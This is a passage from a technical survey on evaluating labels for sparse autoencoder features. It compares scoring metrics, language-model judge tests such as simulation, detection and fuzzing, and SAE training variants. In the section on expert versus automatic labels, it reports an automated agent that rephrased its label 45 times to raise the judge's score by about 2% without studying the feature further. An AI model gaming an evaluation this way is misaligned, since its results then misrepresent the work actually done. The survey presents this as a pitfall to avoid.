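F1, IoU, correlation and AUPRC rank the word label highest. Precision and mean activation difference rank the capitals label highest, even though it misses 98% of the firings. Recall and balanced accuracy rank "expressions of time" highest, even though the feature does not fire on 19 out of 20 tokens that fit that label.

The word scores higher than "endless duration" partly because F1 treats a missed firing and a false prediction as equally bad. A standard variant, $F_2$, gives missed firings four times the weight of false predictions, and under it both labels score about 0.73. Someone who cares even more about missed firings could reasonably prefer the concept. But "expressions of time" would be a poor label for this feature under any sensible weighting, so a score that ranks it first has a problem beyond its weighting.

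### Removing and adding labels at random

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two general tests. Each starts from a unit whose correct label is known, or at least from the best label available:

- Missing Labels Test: change a random half of the ones in $c$ to zeros, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- Extra Labels Test: change random zeros to ones until $c$ has twice as many ones, which imitates a label that is too broad.

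A good score should fall in both tests. The researchers required a fall of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted how often it happened. They used eight groups of units from image and language models, and also simulated ideal units that matched their labels exactly. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units in every test, taking the average over the groups. These are the results for the real units:

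| Score | Fell when labels were removed | Fell when labels were added | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | too broad |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | too broad |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | too broad |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | too broad |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | too narrow |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | too narrow |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | too narrow |
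| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | fails both |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64% | 49% | fails both |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | passes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | passes |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | passes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | passes |

None of the other four scores clearly passed. The 46% for precision is about what chance would produce. Removing labels at random leaves precision the same on average, so in any one trial it is about as likely to rise as to fall.

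AUC, as the term is used here, measures whether the label's values are higher where the feature fires. Inverse AUC, which PRISM uses to score its labels, measures whether the feature's activation is higher where the label fits. The two are easy to mix up, but AUC tends to favour broad labels and inverse AUC narrow ones, so a reader who knows only that a paper "used AUC" can't tell which mistake to expect.

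Some of the passing scores are more dependable than others. In the final layer of one image model that classifies scenes, removing half the labels lowered correlation for 99% of units, but lowered F1 and IoU for only 57%. A separate experiment on units with known labels measured how well each score ranked correct pairs of unit and label above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for F1 and 0.67 for recall. It probably does better partly because it uses the strength of each activation, which F1 discards.

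Cosine similarity came a close second, but it is sensitive to a unit's baseline activation. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of one model's units, the cosine similarity result fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other scores did not change. This matters less for SAE features, which are zero most of the time, but correlation avoids the problem.

Errors in real labels aren't random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real narrower and broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The same scores passed, and the researchers call the results essentially identical, but the rate at which balanced accuracy detected the broader label rose from zero to 65%. A real parent category can be far more than twice as large as the original, which makes the mistake easier to detect.

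### Why rare features make the failures worse

Suppose a feature fires on a share $\gamma$ of inputs and has a perfect label. Doubling the label adds as many false positives as there were true positives. F1 then falls from 1 to 2/3, however rare the feature is. For balanced accuracy, the false positives are spread over all the silent inputs, so the score falls by only:

$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

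Broadening a perfect label to cover twice as many inputs lowers balanced accuracy by 0.056 for a feature that fires on 10% of inputs, but by only 0.0005 for one that fires on 0.1%, as the "forever" feature does. Many SAE features are much rarer than that. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 of the roughly 11.7 million working features fired on an average token, so the average working feature fired on fewer than one token in 39,000. At that frequency, the same broadening would lower balanced accuracy by about 0.00001.

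Scores that favour narrow labels fail for a similar reason. If someone removes half of a rare feature's labels, the firings that lose their labels are averaged with the many inputs on which the feature is silent. They barely change that average, so the mean activation difference stays almost the same.

AUPRC works well for rare features in these tests, but *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is not generally better than AUC when one class is rare. It can also unduly reward improvements in subgroups where positive cases are more common. For a feature label, that could mean rewarding better predictions on the kinds of text where the feature fires most often, at the expense of the others.

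### The choice of silent examples

Few people score a label on a million tokens. They usually take some examples where the feature fires and some where it doesn't, and the second choice can reverse the result. Here is the balanced accuracy of the two main labels with three sets of silent tokens, assuming in the last row that the ten silent "forever" tokens are all from "Forever 21":

| Silent tokens in the test | the word "forever" | expressions of endless duration |
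|---|---|---|
| random | 84.5% | 97.4% |
| only those that fit the concept label | about 84% | 47.5% |
| only those that are "forever" | 34.5% | 97.5% |

In the second row, the concept label is wrong on every silent token, so it gets no credit for the silent half of the test. In the third row, the same is true of the word label. Near-miss negatives can likewise favour either label, so a score based on them depends mostly on which label's near misses are in the test.

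F1 has this problem too, even though it passed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. Those tests used data where firings were as rare as they really are, which isn't the case in an evenly balanced sample. If the test contains all 1,000 firings and 1,000 random silent tokens, the concept label wrongly predicts a firing on only one or two of the silent tokens on average. Its F1 rises from 0.54 to 0.97, while the word label's barely changes, from 0.81 to 0.82. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports a frequency-adjusted F1 alongside the ordinary one because features' firing rates differ by orders of magnitude.

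Top-and-random sampling, which OpenAI used in 2023 and Anthropic later adopted, has the same weakness. Half of the examples are the feature's strongest and half are random. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. For the "forever" feature, there is a 96% chance that the concept label makes no false predictions on 25 random tokens where the feature is silent. If it makes none, and the 25 strongest examples all contain the word "forever" and express the concept, the two labels get the same score.

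### Correcting for the sample

A sample that over-represents firings can still give an unbiased score if each example is weighted by the number of tokens it represents. In a sample of all 1,000 firings and 1,000 random silent tokens, each silent token would count 999 times. The score would still be very noisy, because about a fifth of such samples would contain no false predictions by the concept label.

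Deliberately looking for likely false predictions and then giving them less weight works better. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this for neurons in image models in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They used a model that was inexpensive to run to guess which pictures fitted each label, and chose pictures mainly where the guess and the activation suggested a large effect on the correlation. They then multiplied each picture's contribution by $p/q$, where $p$ is the probability that random sampling would pick it and $q$ is the probability that their method would. This gave similar accuracy with about a thirtieth of the pictures.

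When a label is rare, human raters can wrongly apply it far more often than they correctly apply it. The paid raters in this study were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, people checking a million tokens for expressions of endless duration would correctly mark about 2,200 of them and wrongly mark about 130,000. Even when two such raters agree that a label fits an input, there is only a 31% chance that they're right if the label fits 1% of inputs and their errors are independent. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with the cheap model's prediction, which cut the number of ratings needed by about another factor of five.

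The full comparison covered 1,000 pairs of neuron and label and cost 72 cents per pair. The best method, which produced labels designed to fit the whole range of activations, had an average correlation of 0.19. Two methods that used language models to describe the strongest examples averaged about 0.12, partly because their labels were too specific. These two methods might do better on SAE features, whose strongest examples are more representative.

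Some of these numbers need far more data than others. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a bound on the error of a share estimated from $m$ relevant inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is no more than:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The relevant inputs for precision are those that fit the label. By this formula, estimating the precision of "the word 'forever'" to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 185 such inputs, which means sampling about 264,000 random tokens. The bound is conservative, and one can find a word by searching the text, but no search can find every expression of endless duration.

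### Why generated texts favour narrow labels

Having a language model write texts that fit the label avoids this search, but the resulting scores favour narrow labels. The method treats the generated texts as fitting the label and everything in a comparison corpus as not fitting it. Some corpus texts do fit, so the list $c$ wrongly marks them as non-matching. Researchers then choose scores that are robust to these errors, such as inverse AUC and mean activation difference, but those same scores can't detect a label that is too narrow.

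As with SAGE's generated sentences, the label "'FOREVER' in capitals" would look perfect, because nothing in the test asks about the other 980 firings.

Such scores are still good at exposing labels that are too broad. *FADE*, an evaluation system by Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), uses generated texts for a score called clarity, which is inverse AUC rescaled so that 0 is chance. In one example, a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" has the label "belt". Clarity is low because the generated texts about belts don't activate the feature. Two other scores, which use real texts selected by activation, are high despite the overly broad label because the texts that activate the feature do contain "belt".

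Clarity also fell more than the other scores when the dictionary grew. For Neuronpedia's labels in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average clarity dropped from 0.43 with about 16,000 features to 0.29 with about 65,000, while the real-text scores dropped by only 0.03 and 0.04. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split concepts into finer parts, which the labelling model can't name precisely. That fits the coffee features, whose labels named their shared subject but not what set each one apart.

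Tian and colleagues had a language model write texts similar to a feature's examples. The texts were less likely to activate the feature when the prompt also included the feature's automatic label.

Because both mistakes are common, generated texts are best used to estimate precision and real texts to estimate recall. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining the two into an F1 score. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which labels neurons in image models, reports mean activation and AUC on generated images and correlation on real ones. Separate numbers like these help show whether a label is too broad or too narrow. Ma and colleagues found that automatic labels tend to be too broad, which is a good reason to include precision.

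### Labels that get the same score

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement for a score, but it is little help in choosing a level of abstraction. The tests assume that one concept is correct and compare it with a smaller or larger version of itself. A word and its meaning can each cover inputs that the other doesn't, so neither is a smaller version of the other.

Two labels that fit exactly the same inputs in a test set get the same score from any formula based on which inputs each label fits. If a corpus expresses endless duration only with the word "forever", and the word always has that meaning there, the lexical and conceptual labels would tie on all 18 scores. More text of the same kind wouldn't break the tie, but text where the word or the idea appears without the other would.

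Even when the corpus contains such texts, they may hardly affect the score. Suppose again that the ten silent "forever" tokens are all from "Forever 21". A label that excludes them, "the word 'forever' when it means endless duration", has an F1 of 0.817, compared with 0.812 for the word alone. Those ten tokens are the best evidence that the feature responds to more than spelling, but excluding them raises F1 by only half a percentage point. A labeller should therefore report the result for them separately.

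The experiments with language models don't help here either, because their units were final-layer neurons that predict particular tokens, so every correct label was lexical. The results show how the scores handle labels that cover too many or too few inputs, but they don't include any conceptual features in a language model.

Yan and colleagues' method for finding the right label has a similar limit. They resample the test data many times, record which label wins each time, and keep a set of frequent winners. They can guarantee that this set probably contains the right label only if that label beats every other by a fixed margin, and labels for a word and for its meaning often score too closely for that. The set is still useful because it shows when the data don't clearly favour one label. If "the word 'forever'" wins in 55 resamples and "endless duration" in 45, it is more honest to give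 both.

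## What language-model judges reward

The scores in the last section all depend on knowing which inputs fit a label. A language model usually decides this because people are slow and expensive. This judge reads the label and some texts, then predicts where the feature fires. A label can therefore score lower because the judge misapplied it, or higher because the test was easy.

### Predicting activations token by token

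Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced a test called simulation, in which the judge predicts how strongly a unit activates on every token. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to SAE features as follows:

1. Record the feature's activation on every token of 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
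2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations and ask for a label.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the label and ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The first five features in one of their dictionaries had these scores:

| Label, shortened | Simulation score |
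|---|---|
| the number "5", and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| the letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |

Five features are too few to prove much, but it isn't surprising that the labels for characters did best. A judge can easily find a "W" in a text, but it has to guess which words in a court report count as legal terms.

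OpenAI labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but only a little over 1,000 labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the top 0.6% of labels were unreliable, with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. It also found no evidence that these neurons had a causal role matching their labels. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) is more positive about OpenAI's work, which had found that simulation scores were a reasonable guide to a neuron's causal importance.

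Simulation tends to favour broad labels. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A judge given only the label "the word 'stop'" can predict that the feature fires on every "stop" and still get a high correlation, because the test contains few cases where "stop" follows other words.

A label can also score well by identifying the right passages without identifying the right tokens. For 400 of OpenAI's neurons, Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested a predictor that gave every token its passage's true average activation. Its mean correlation was 0.29, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's simulations. No real judge knows the true averages, but the result shows how much of the score depends on telling strongly activating passages from random ones. A label naming the topic of the strongly activating passages could separate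 them from the random ones even if the feature responded to only one word in them.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive because the judge has to produce a number for each token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, propose two cheaper tests that only need yes-or-no answers:

- Detection: the judge reads the label and a passage, and says whether the passage activates the feature.
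- Fuzzing: the judge reads the label and a passage with some tokens marked, and says whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.

With Llama 70B as the judge, they estimate that scoring 100,000 features costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and $18,700 by token-by-token simulation.

In EleutherAI's original version, detection used 50 activating passages (five from each tenth of the activation range) and 20 random non-activating passages. Fuzzing used 70 activating passages, with the right tokens marked in 50 and randomly chosen wrong tokens marked in 20.

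The two tests can treat breadth very differently. Suppose a judge applies three labels for the invented "forever" feature perfectly. Passages are 32 tokens long, expressions that fit the labels are scattered at random, and fuzzing marks one token per passage. The balanced accuracy is then:

| Label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| the word "forever" | 84.5% | 84.8% |
| expressions of endless duration | 97.4% | 95.3% |
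| expressions of time | 99.0% | 77.0% |

Fuzzing counts against a broad label only when a misplaced mark happens to land on something that fits the label, while detection counts against it whenever anything in a silent passage fits. About 46% of silent passages contain an expression of time, so detection heavily penalises the label "expressions of time". But "endless duration" still scores higher on both tests than the word itself, even though the feature is silent on 62% of the tokens that fit that description.

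Labels at the wrong level also score differently on detection and fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues note that a label naming a token but not its context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the token is common. For the feature for "the" in mathematical writing, the label "the word 'the'" is enough to judge the marks in fuzzing, but it is almost useless for detection because most passages contain "the". The label "mathematical writing" should do well on detection, but its fuzzing score depends on where the wrong marks are. The judge can reject them by subject alone if they are in passages where the feature is inactive, as in the Neuronpedia tests that Chen examined, but not if they are on other words in the same mathematical passages.

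EleutherAI found that its judge was very bad at recognising wrongly marked passages. A good fuzzing score may therefore come mainly from the judge accepting correct marks.

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 labels against at least five passages each. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. However, people rated how well a label described a given passage, so their ratings probably reflect recall more than precision.

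### What FADE measures besides

FADE, the system from Puri and colleagues that scores labels on generated texts, also has a judge rate real texts chosen from different parts of the activation range. The judge marks the label's concept as absent, partly present or clearly present, and FADE drops the texts in the middle category. It then calculates two scores:

- Responsiveness measures how consistently texts that express the concept activate the feature more than texts that don't, with 0 for chance.
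- Purity measures whether the strongest activations are all on texts that express the concept.

For steering, a third score called faithfulness tests whether changing the feature's strength makes the model write about the concept. If $R_0$ is the share of continuations that express the concept with the feature switched off, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength tested, then:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\,0)}{1 - R_0}$$

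Neuronpedia's labels for a dictionary of about 16,000 features averaged only 0.17 for faithfulness, compared with 0.67 for responsiveness and 0.60 for purity. So labels that describe a feature's inputs fairly well often give little information about its effect.

Having several scores helps to show what is wrong with a label. A label that is too narrow can score well on clarity, which is measured with generated texts, but poorly on purity, because most of the texts that activate the feature don't fit the label. A label that is too broad can score poorly on clarity, and also on responsiveness and purity if the sample includes enough texts that fit the label but activate the feature weakly or not at all, as happened with one of Puri and colleagues' examples.

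Selecting labels by simulation score hides some of these problems. Puri and colleagues examined labels that a model trained on high-scoring labels wrote for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than the average label on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

Scores also depend on the judge's ability. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly containing it, but only 45% of those it rated as partly containing it. Dropping the partial cases makes the scores more stable, but those cases are often the ones needed to decide how broad a label should be.

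### Experts' labels that scored worse

Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, checked automatic labels by hand for the first 50 features of one SAE, from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The labels came from Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software. They judged that 19 of the 50 (38%) had failed:

| Failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| too broad or too narrow | 7 | listed tokens but missed a pattern at paragraph breaks |
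| described inputs when the feature was really about the output | 7 | missed that a feature anticipates words about applications |
| factually wrong | 2 | "short substrings" for tokens ending in "u" |
| unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words listing days and times |

They then compared three sources of labels on 27 features. Interpretability researchers wrote one set using Neuronpedia, their own test prompts and steering. An automated agent with similar tools wrote another, and Delphi wrote the third. The embedding test in the table converts labels and passages into vectors, so it needs no judge. It checks whether a label is closer to the passages that activate the feature than to those that don't.

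| Labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

One feature fires in the phrase "so far". Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. An expert labeled the feature as firing on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and that label scored 59%.

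The results also varied with how much of a feature's activation fell on its single most common token. This is a stricter measure of token concentration than the one based on 30 tokens.

| Share on the most common token | Features | Human experts | Agent | Delphi | Best for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0.5 | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
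| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| under 0.1 | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 76.7% |

Features that mostly follow one token were the easiest to label well. For the most diffuse features, even the best label averaged only 77%. That could mean nobody found the right label, the judge couldn't apply it, or the feature has no simple pattern. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* makes the general point that scores based on labels mix the quality of the label with the interpretability of the feature.

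### Whether the judge or the labels were at fault

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' labels were better and that the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had trouble with their qualifications. The "so far" case strongly supports this. Every passage containing "so far" also fits the expert's label, and in detection the judge doesn't have to identify which token activates the feature. A judge that applied the longer label correctly would therefore have recognised at least as many activating passages as it did with Delphi's label. The expert's label could only have caused such a low score if most of the non-activating passages contained "thus far" or "to date", which is very unlikely if they were random.

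Even on the five features with the most concentrated activation, the experts trailed Delphi by about 20 points. People with the full set of tools are unlikely to have misunderstood features with over half their activation on one token.

Earlier comparisons suggest that the style of the labels mattered. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4's neuron labels scored worse than human ones, and Paulo and colleagues found that automatic and human labels for SAE features scored about the same. The experts in this study had to meet criteria that the score doesn't reward, such as covering edge cases and describing effects on the output.

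But the evidence that the experts' labels were more accurate is weak, because Parkhamchuk and Payne assessed them against their own criteria. The labels' good embedding scores suggest that they usually identified the right subject, but the embedding test had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study. One expert label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. The judge may have rejected nearly every passage; a judge that always answered "no" would score 29% with EleutherAI's original mix. Or the label may have been wrong, although it did well in manual tests.

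Even a true label is worse in one respect if a capable reader can't apply it. People reading "activates on 'to' as part of 'to date'" might make the same mistakes as the judge. The best test would be to have other people predict the feature's activations from both sets of labels. For the "so far" feature, a text search could measure the precision and recall of both labels without any judge.

The judge probably caused much of the gap, but we can't tell how much. The comparison covers 27 features from one layer of one SAE, with one judge model. It also doesn't support another of Parkhamchuk and Payne's tentative conclusions, that the automatic methods had reached a ceiling. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent, so there was room for higher scores.

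That script also shows the danger of optimising for the judge. On one feature, the agent tested four theories and then rephrased its label 45 times to gain about 2%, without investigating the feature any further. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's. But agents can avoid this problem, since the one in *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* improved on one-shot automatic labels by testing competing hypotheses against several measures.

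### Why output labels do badly

About 15% of the features that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined were better described by their effect on the output, and they report that all the automatic methods described these features wrongly. The experts labelled one of these features as predicting a next token related to applications. Their label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. The agent could have found such effects by steering, but it rarely did, because steering didn't improve its score.

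To apply an output label in a detection test, the judge has to work out what another model is about to predict. EleutherAI found a feature in Pythia that fires on function words and punctuation and promotes words such as "her" and "she". With the label "promotes gendered pronouns", the judge must guess whether Pythia would expect a pronoun next, which is much harder than finding one in the text.

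Paulo and colleagues propose intervention scoring. The judge reads text the model wrote normally and text it wrote while the feature was altered, and the score measures how much more likely the judge finds the label given the altered text. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so a low fuzzing score can mean that the label describes what activates the feature when it should describe how the feature affects the model's output.

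### Good scores from models that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether fuzzing scores can distinguish a trained model from a random one. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three random versions of each: one with its weights from before training, one with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, and one that kept only the trained vectors for converting tokens to and from activations. Llama 3.1 70B labelled and judged 100 features from each SAE.

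In the largest model, the random versions' fuzzing scores were close to those of the trained version. Scores fell to about chance only in the control that replaced the input with random noise.

Random networks can do this well because their activations still preserve information about the input words. "Papers" enters the network as the same vector each time, and the random weights transform that vector in a consistent way. An SAE can then find a direction for "papers", even though the network has never learned what papers are.

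One feature in an untrained model fired on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Its automatic label began "Nouns denoting people who train others". The model couldn't have learned that concept, and not all of the passages fit it. Another untrained feature fired on "papers", and its label included an explanation that the word refers to written documents, as if the feature responded to that meaning.

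Features whose strongest texts all share a word are easy to label, and easy to score because the judge only has to look for that word. Even a conceptual label may do well in fuzzing. If the correct mark is on "trainers" and the wrong marks are on words like "the" and "your", the label "people who train others" is usually enough to tell them apart.

Token entropy measures how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. It rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. In the random models, features with higher entropy tended to have lower fuzzing scores. This relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some features had both high entropy and high scores. Those features are the best candidates for conceptual labels, though some could be responding to grammar instead.

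Heap and colleagues found that scores were relatively low for random versions of small models such as Pythia-70M, and that the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had also found that automatic scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. The failure to distinguish trained models from random ones therefore affects larger models, where people most need the scores to be informative. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs find something meaningful in trained models.

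### Passing the test without reading the label

The way a test is built can also reveal the answers. Chen studied 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 features. The silent passages averaged 3.6 marked tokens, and the activating ones averaged 1.9. A rule based only on the number of marks had a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language-model judges. The rule required knowing in advance how many marks the silent passages contained. A version without that information scored 90.2% on 500 other features, compared with 84.4% for the judges.

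Chen found no sign that the judges were counting marks, and removing the differences in marking didn't change the score level of the one judge tested. But a fuzzing score of 84% isn't impressive by itself, since a rule that ignores the label can score higher. Chen didn't find that published rankings of features or dictionaries were wrong.

Scores for individual features also vary a lot from one test to another. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between features, where 1 is perfectly reliable. When the labels were only paraphrased, this share was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection in the two models tested, but 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. A fuzzing score can therefore depend heavily on a label's wording, even if the meaning stays the same.

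Every test had low reliability when new example texts were drawn, at 0.18 and 0.07 for detection, 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing, and about zero for simulation. Average scores barely changed, so a comparison based on many features can look stable even when the ranking of individual features is mostly chance.

### What to report beside the score

The best additional evidence depends on the level of the label:

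| Label | What the judge tends to reward | What it tends to penalise | What to report as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | one easily recognised word or phrase | exceptions and lists of alternatives | precision and recall from a text search |
| Syntactic | a pattern visible in the marked tokens | patterns that also occur in most silent passages | results on minimal pairs and on new vocabulary |
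| Conceptual | a familiar topic, even if the feature only follows a word | fine distinctions between related meanings | results on paraphrases without the favourite words, and token entropy |
| Output | little, unless the promoted words also appear in the input | effects that the judge can't see in the text | an intervention or steering score |

Syntactic labels are particularly hard to judge by detection. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's study, the label "function words in narrative text" scored 39% on detection and 68% on fuzzing, while "month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% and 99%. Almost every passage contains function words, so the judge can't easily use the first label to tell which passages activate the feature.

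At any level of abstraction, it helps to have the same judge score the feature with another feature's label, and to report that score too. In one of Chen's simulation tests, the average correlation was 0.33 with the real labels and 0.01 with shuffled ones, which is good evidence that the real labels were useful. Other useful baselines are the best rule that ignores the label and, for claims about what a model has learned, a random version of the model. A labeller comparing two labels for one feature should use the same texts for both and repeat the comparison on several samples.

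Someone should still read the label and the texts. *DECODE* used automatic scores alone to sort features into five categories, such as well explained or incoherent. The average F1 across the categories was 0.36, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for individual experts sorting by hand.

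## Training dictionaries that find meaning rather than wording

Labellers can only name the features a dictionary contains. If most of those features respond to particular words, most of the accurate labels will be about wording, however good the tests are. Several research groups have therefore changed how they train SAEs, aiming for more features that track what a text is about.

### Why rebuilding single tokens favours words

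An ordinary SAE reconstructs each token's activation vector separately. Much of that vector encodes the token itself, its position and what is likely to come next, so a feature for one word can greatly reduce reconstruction error wherever that word appears. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, point out that this objective does not make the SAE separate broad characteristics of a text from details of single tokens. Both kinds of information compete for the same few active features.

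The result can be very repetitive. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* lists dozens of features for the word "the" in one layer of a public SAE.

### A proof that sparsity keeps the cue

Ma and colleagues, whose injection tests found that many supposed reasoning features respond to a few inserted words, also give a mathematical reason to expect this. They treat the activation vector of a reasoning text as the sum of two parts:

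$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a cue, such as the word "wait", that appears with the same strength $a$ every time. The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, including their phrasing and how they divide the problem into steps. It spreads over $k-1$ other directions, and its coordinate in each is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/(k-1)$, so its expected squared length is 1 however many directions there are.

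The dictionary has one feature for each of the $k$ directions, all at right angles, and the strengths minimise:

$$\|h - Wz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Because the directions are at right angles, each strength can be calculated separately. If $x_i$ is the coordinate of $h$ in direction $i$, the best strength is $x_i$ moved towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or zero if $x_i$ is smaller than that:

$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max(|x_i| - \lambda/2,\; 0)$$

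The cue loses only $\lambda/2$. The other part has a typical coordinate of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, which shrinks as $k$ grows, until nearly all its coordinates fall below the threshold. The theorem limits how much of it survives:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right] \le b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here is what the thresholding rule gives for $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, measured by squared length:

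| Directions the varying part covers | Cue kept | Varying part kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 59% |
| 100 | 81% | 15% |
| 400 | 81% | 1.2% |

TopK SAEs have a similar problem. With five active features and 1,000 varying directions, Ma and colleagues' bound implies that at most about 9% of the varying part survives on average, while the cue survives in full if it is among the five largest coordinates.

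Feature absorption isn't the cause of this loss, which happens even though the dictionary already contains every direction it needs.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions, including that features are all at right angles, which real features aren't. It also covers only how a finished dictionary encodes a vector, not how training finds the dictionary. The most important assumption is that $g$ averages to zero and has no preferred direction, so pieces of reasoning have nothing in common except the cue. If they also shared a direction for reasoning itself, that direction would survive for the same reason as the cue. The theorem therefore shows that sparsity favours stable, compact components over spread-out ones. A word is often the compact component, but so is a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge, which has its own direction in Claude 3 Sonnet. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation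 for their experiments.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change what the first features in a dictionary must do. Bussmann and colleagues choose several sizes $m$, from small to the full dictionary, and require the first $m$ features to rebuild the activation by themselves at every size:

$$\sum_{m} \left\| h - \left(W_{1:m}\,z_{1:m} + b\right) \right\|^2$$

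Here $W_{1:m}$ holds the decoder directions of the first $m$ features. A separate rule limits how many features can be active, and a small extra term revives unused ones.

A "punctuation" feature in the smallest dictionary of a Matryoshka SAE still has to fire on commas, because that dictionary must reconstruct them without the later "comma" feature. In a toy model, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, but the Matryoshka SAE's general feature stayed active when a specific one fired. The Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction was slightly worse.

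This mainly changes breadth, though. A feature for all punctuation is broader than one for commas, but it isn't conceptual. The public SAE with dozens of features for "the" was a Matryoshka SAE. The broad features may not be very stable either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that the same useful features won't necessarily reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

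*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the hierarchy into the SAE itself. Each general feature has its own small SAE, which runs only when the general feature is active and can add one narrower feature. The training objective penalises the error of the full reconstruction, plus a tenth of the error from using the general features alone. In one example, a "marriage" feature also fires on "Shaadi", the Hindi word for marriage, and has narrower features for divorce and engagement. A labeller can name the general and narrower features together, as in "marriage: divorce".

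### Features that stay steady between tokens

Temporal SAEs use the fact that a text's subject usually lasts longer than any one word. They set aside a fifth of the dictionary for high-level features and train it with this objective:

$$\|h_t - \hat{h}_t^{\text{high}}\|^2 + \|h_t - \hat{h}_t\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{contrast}}$$

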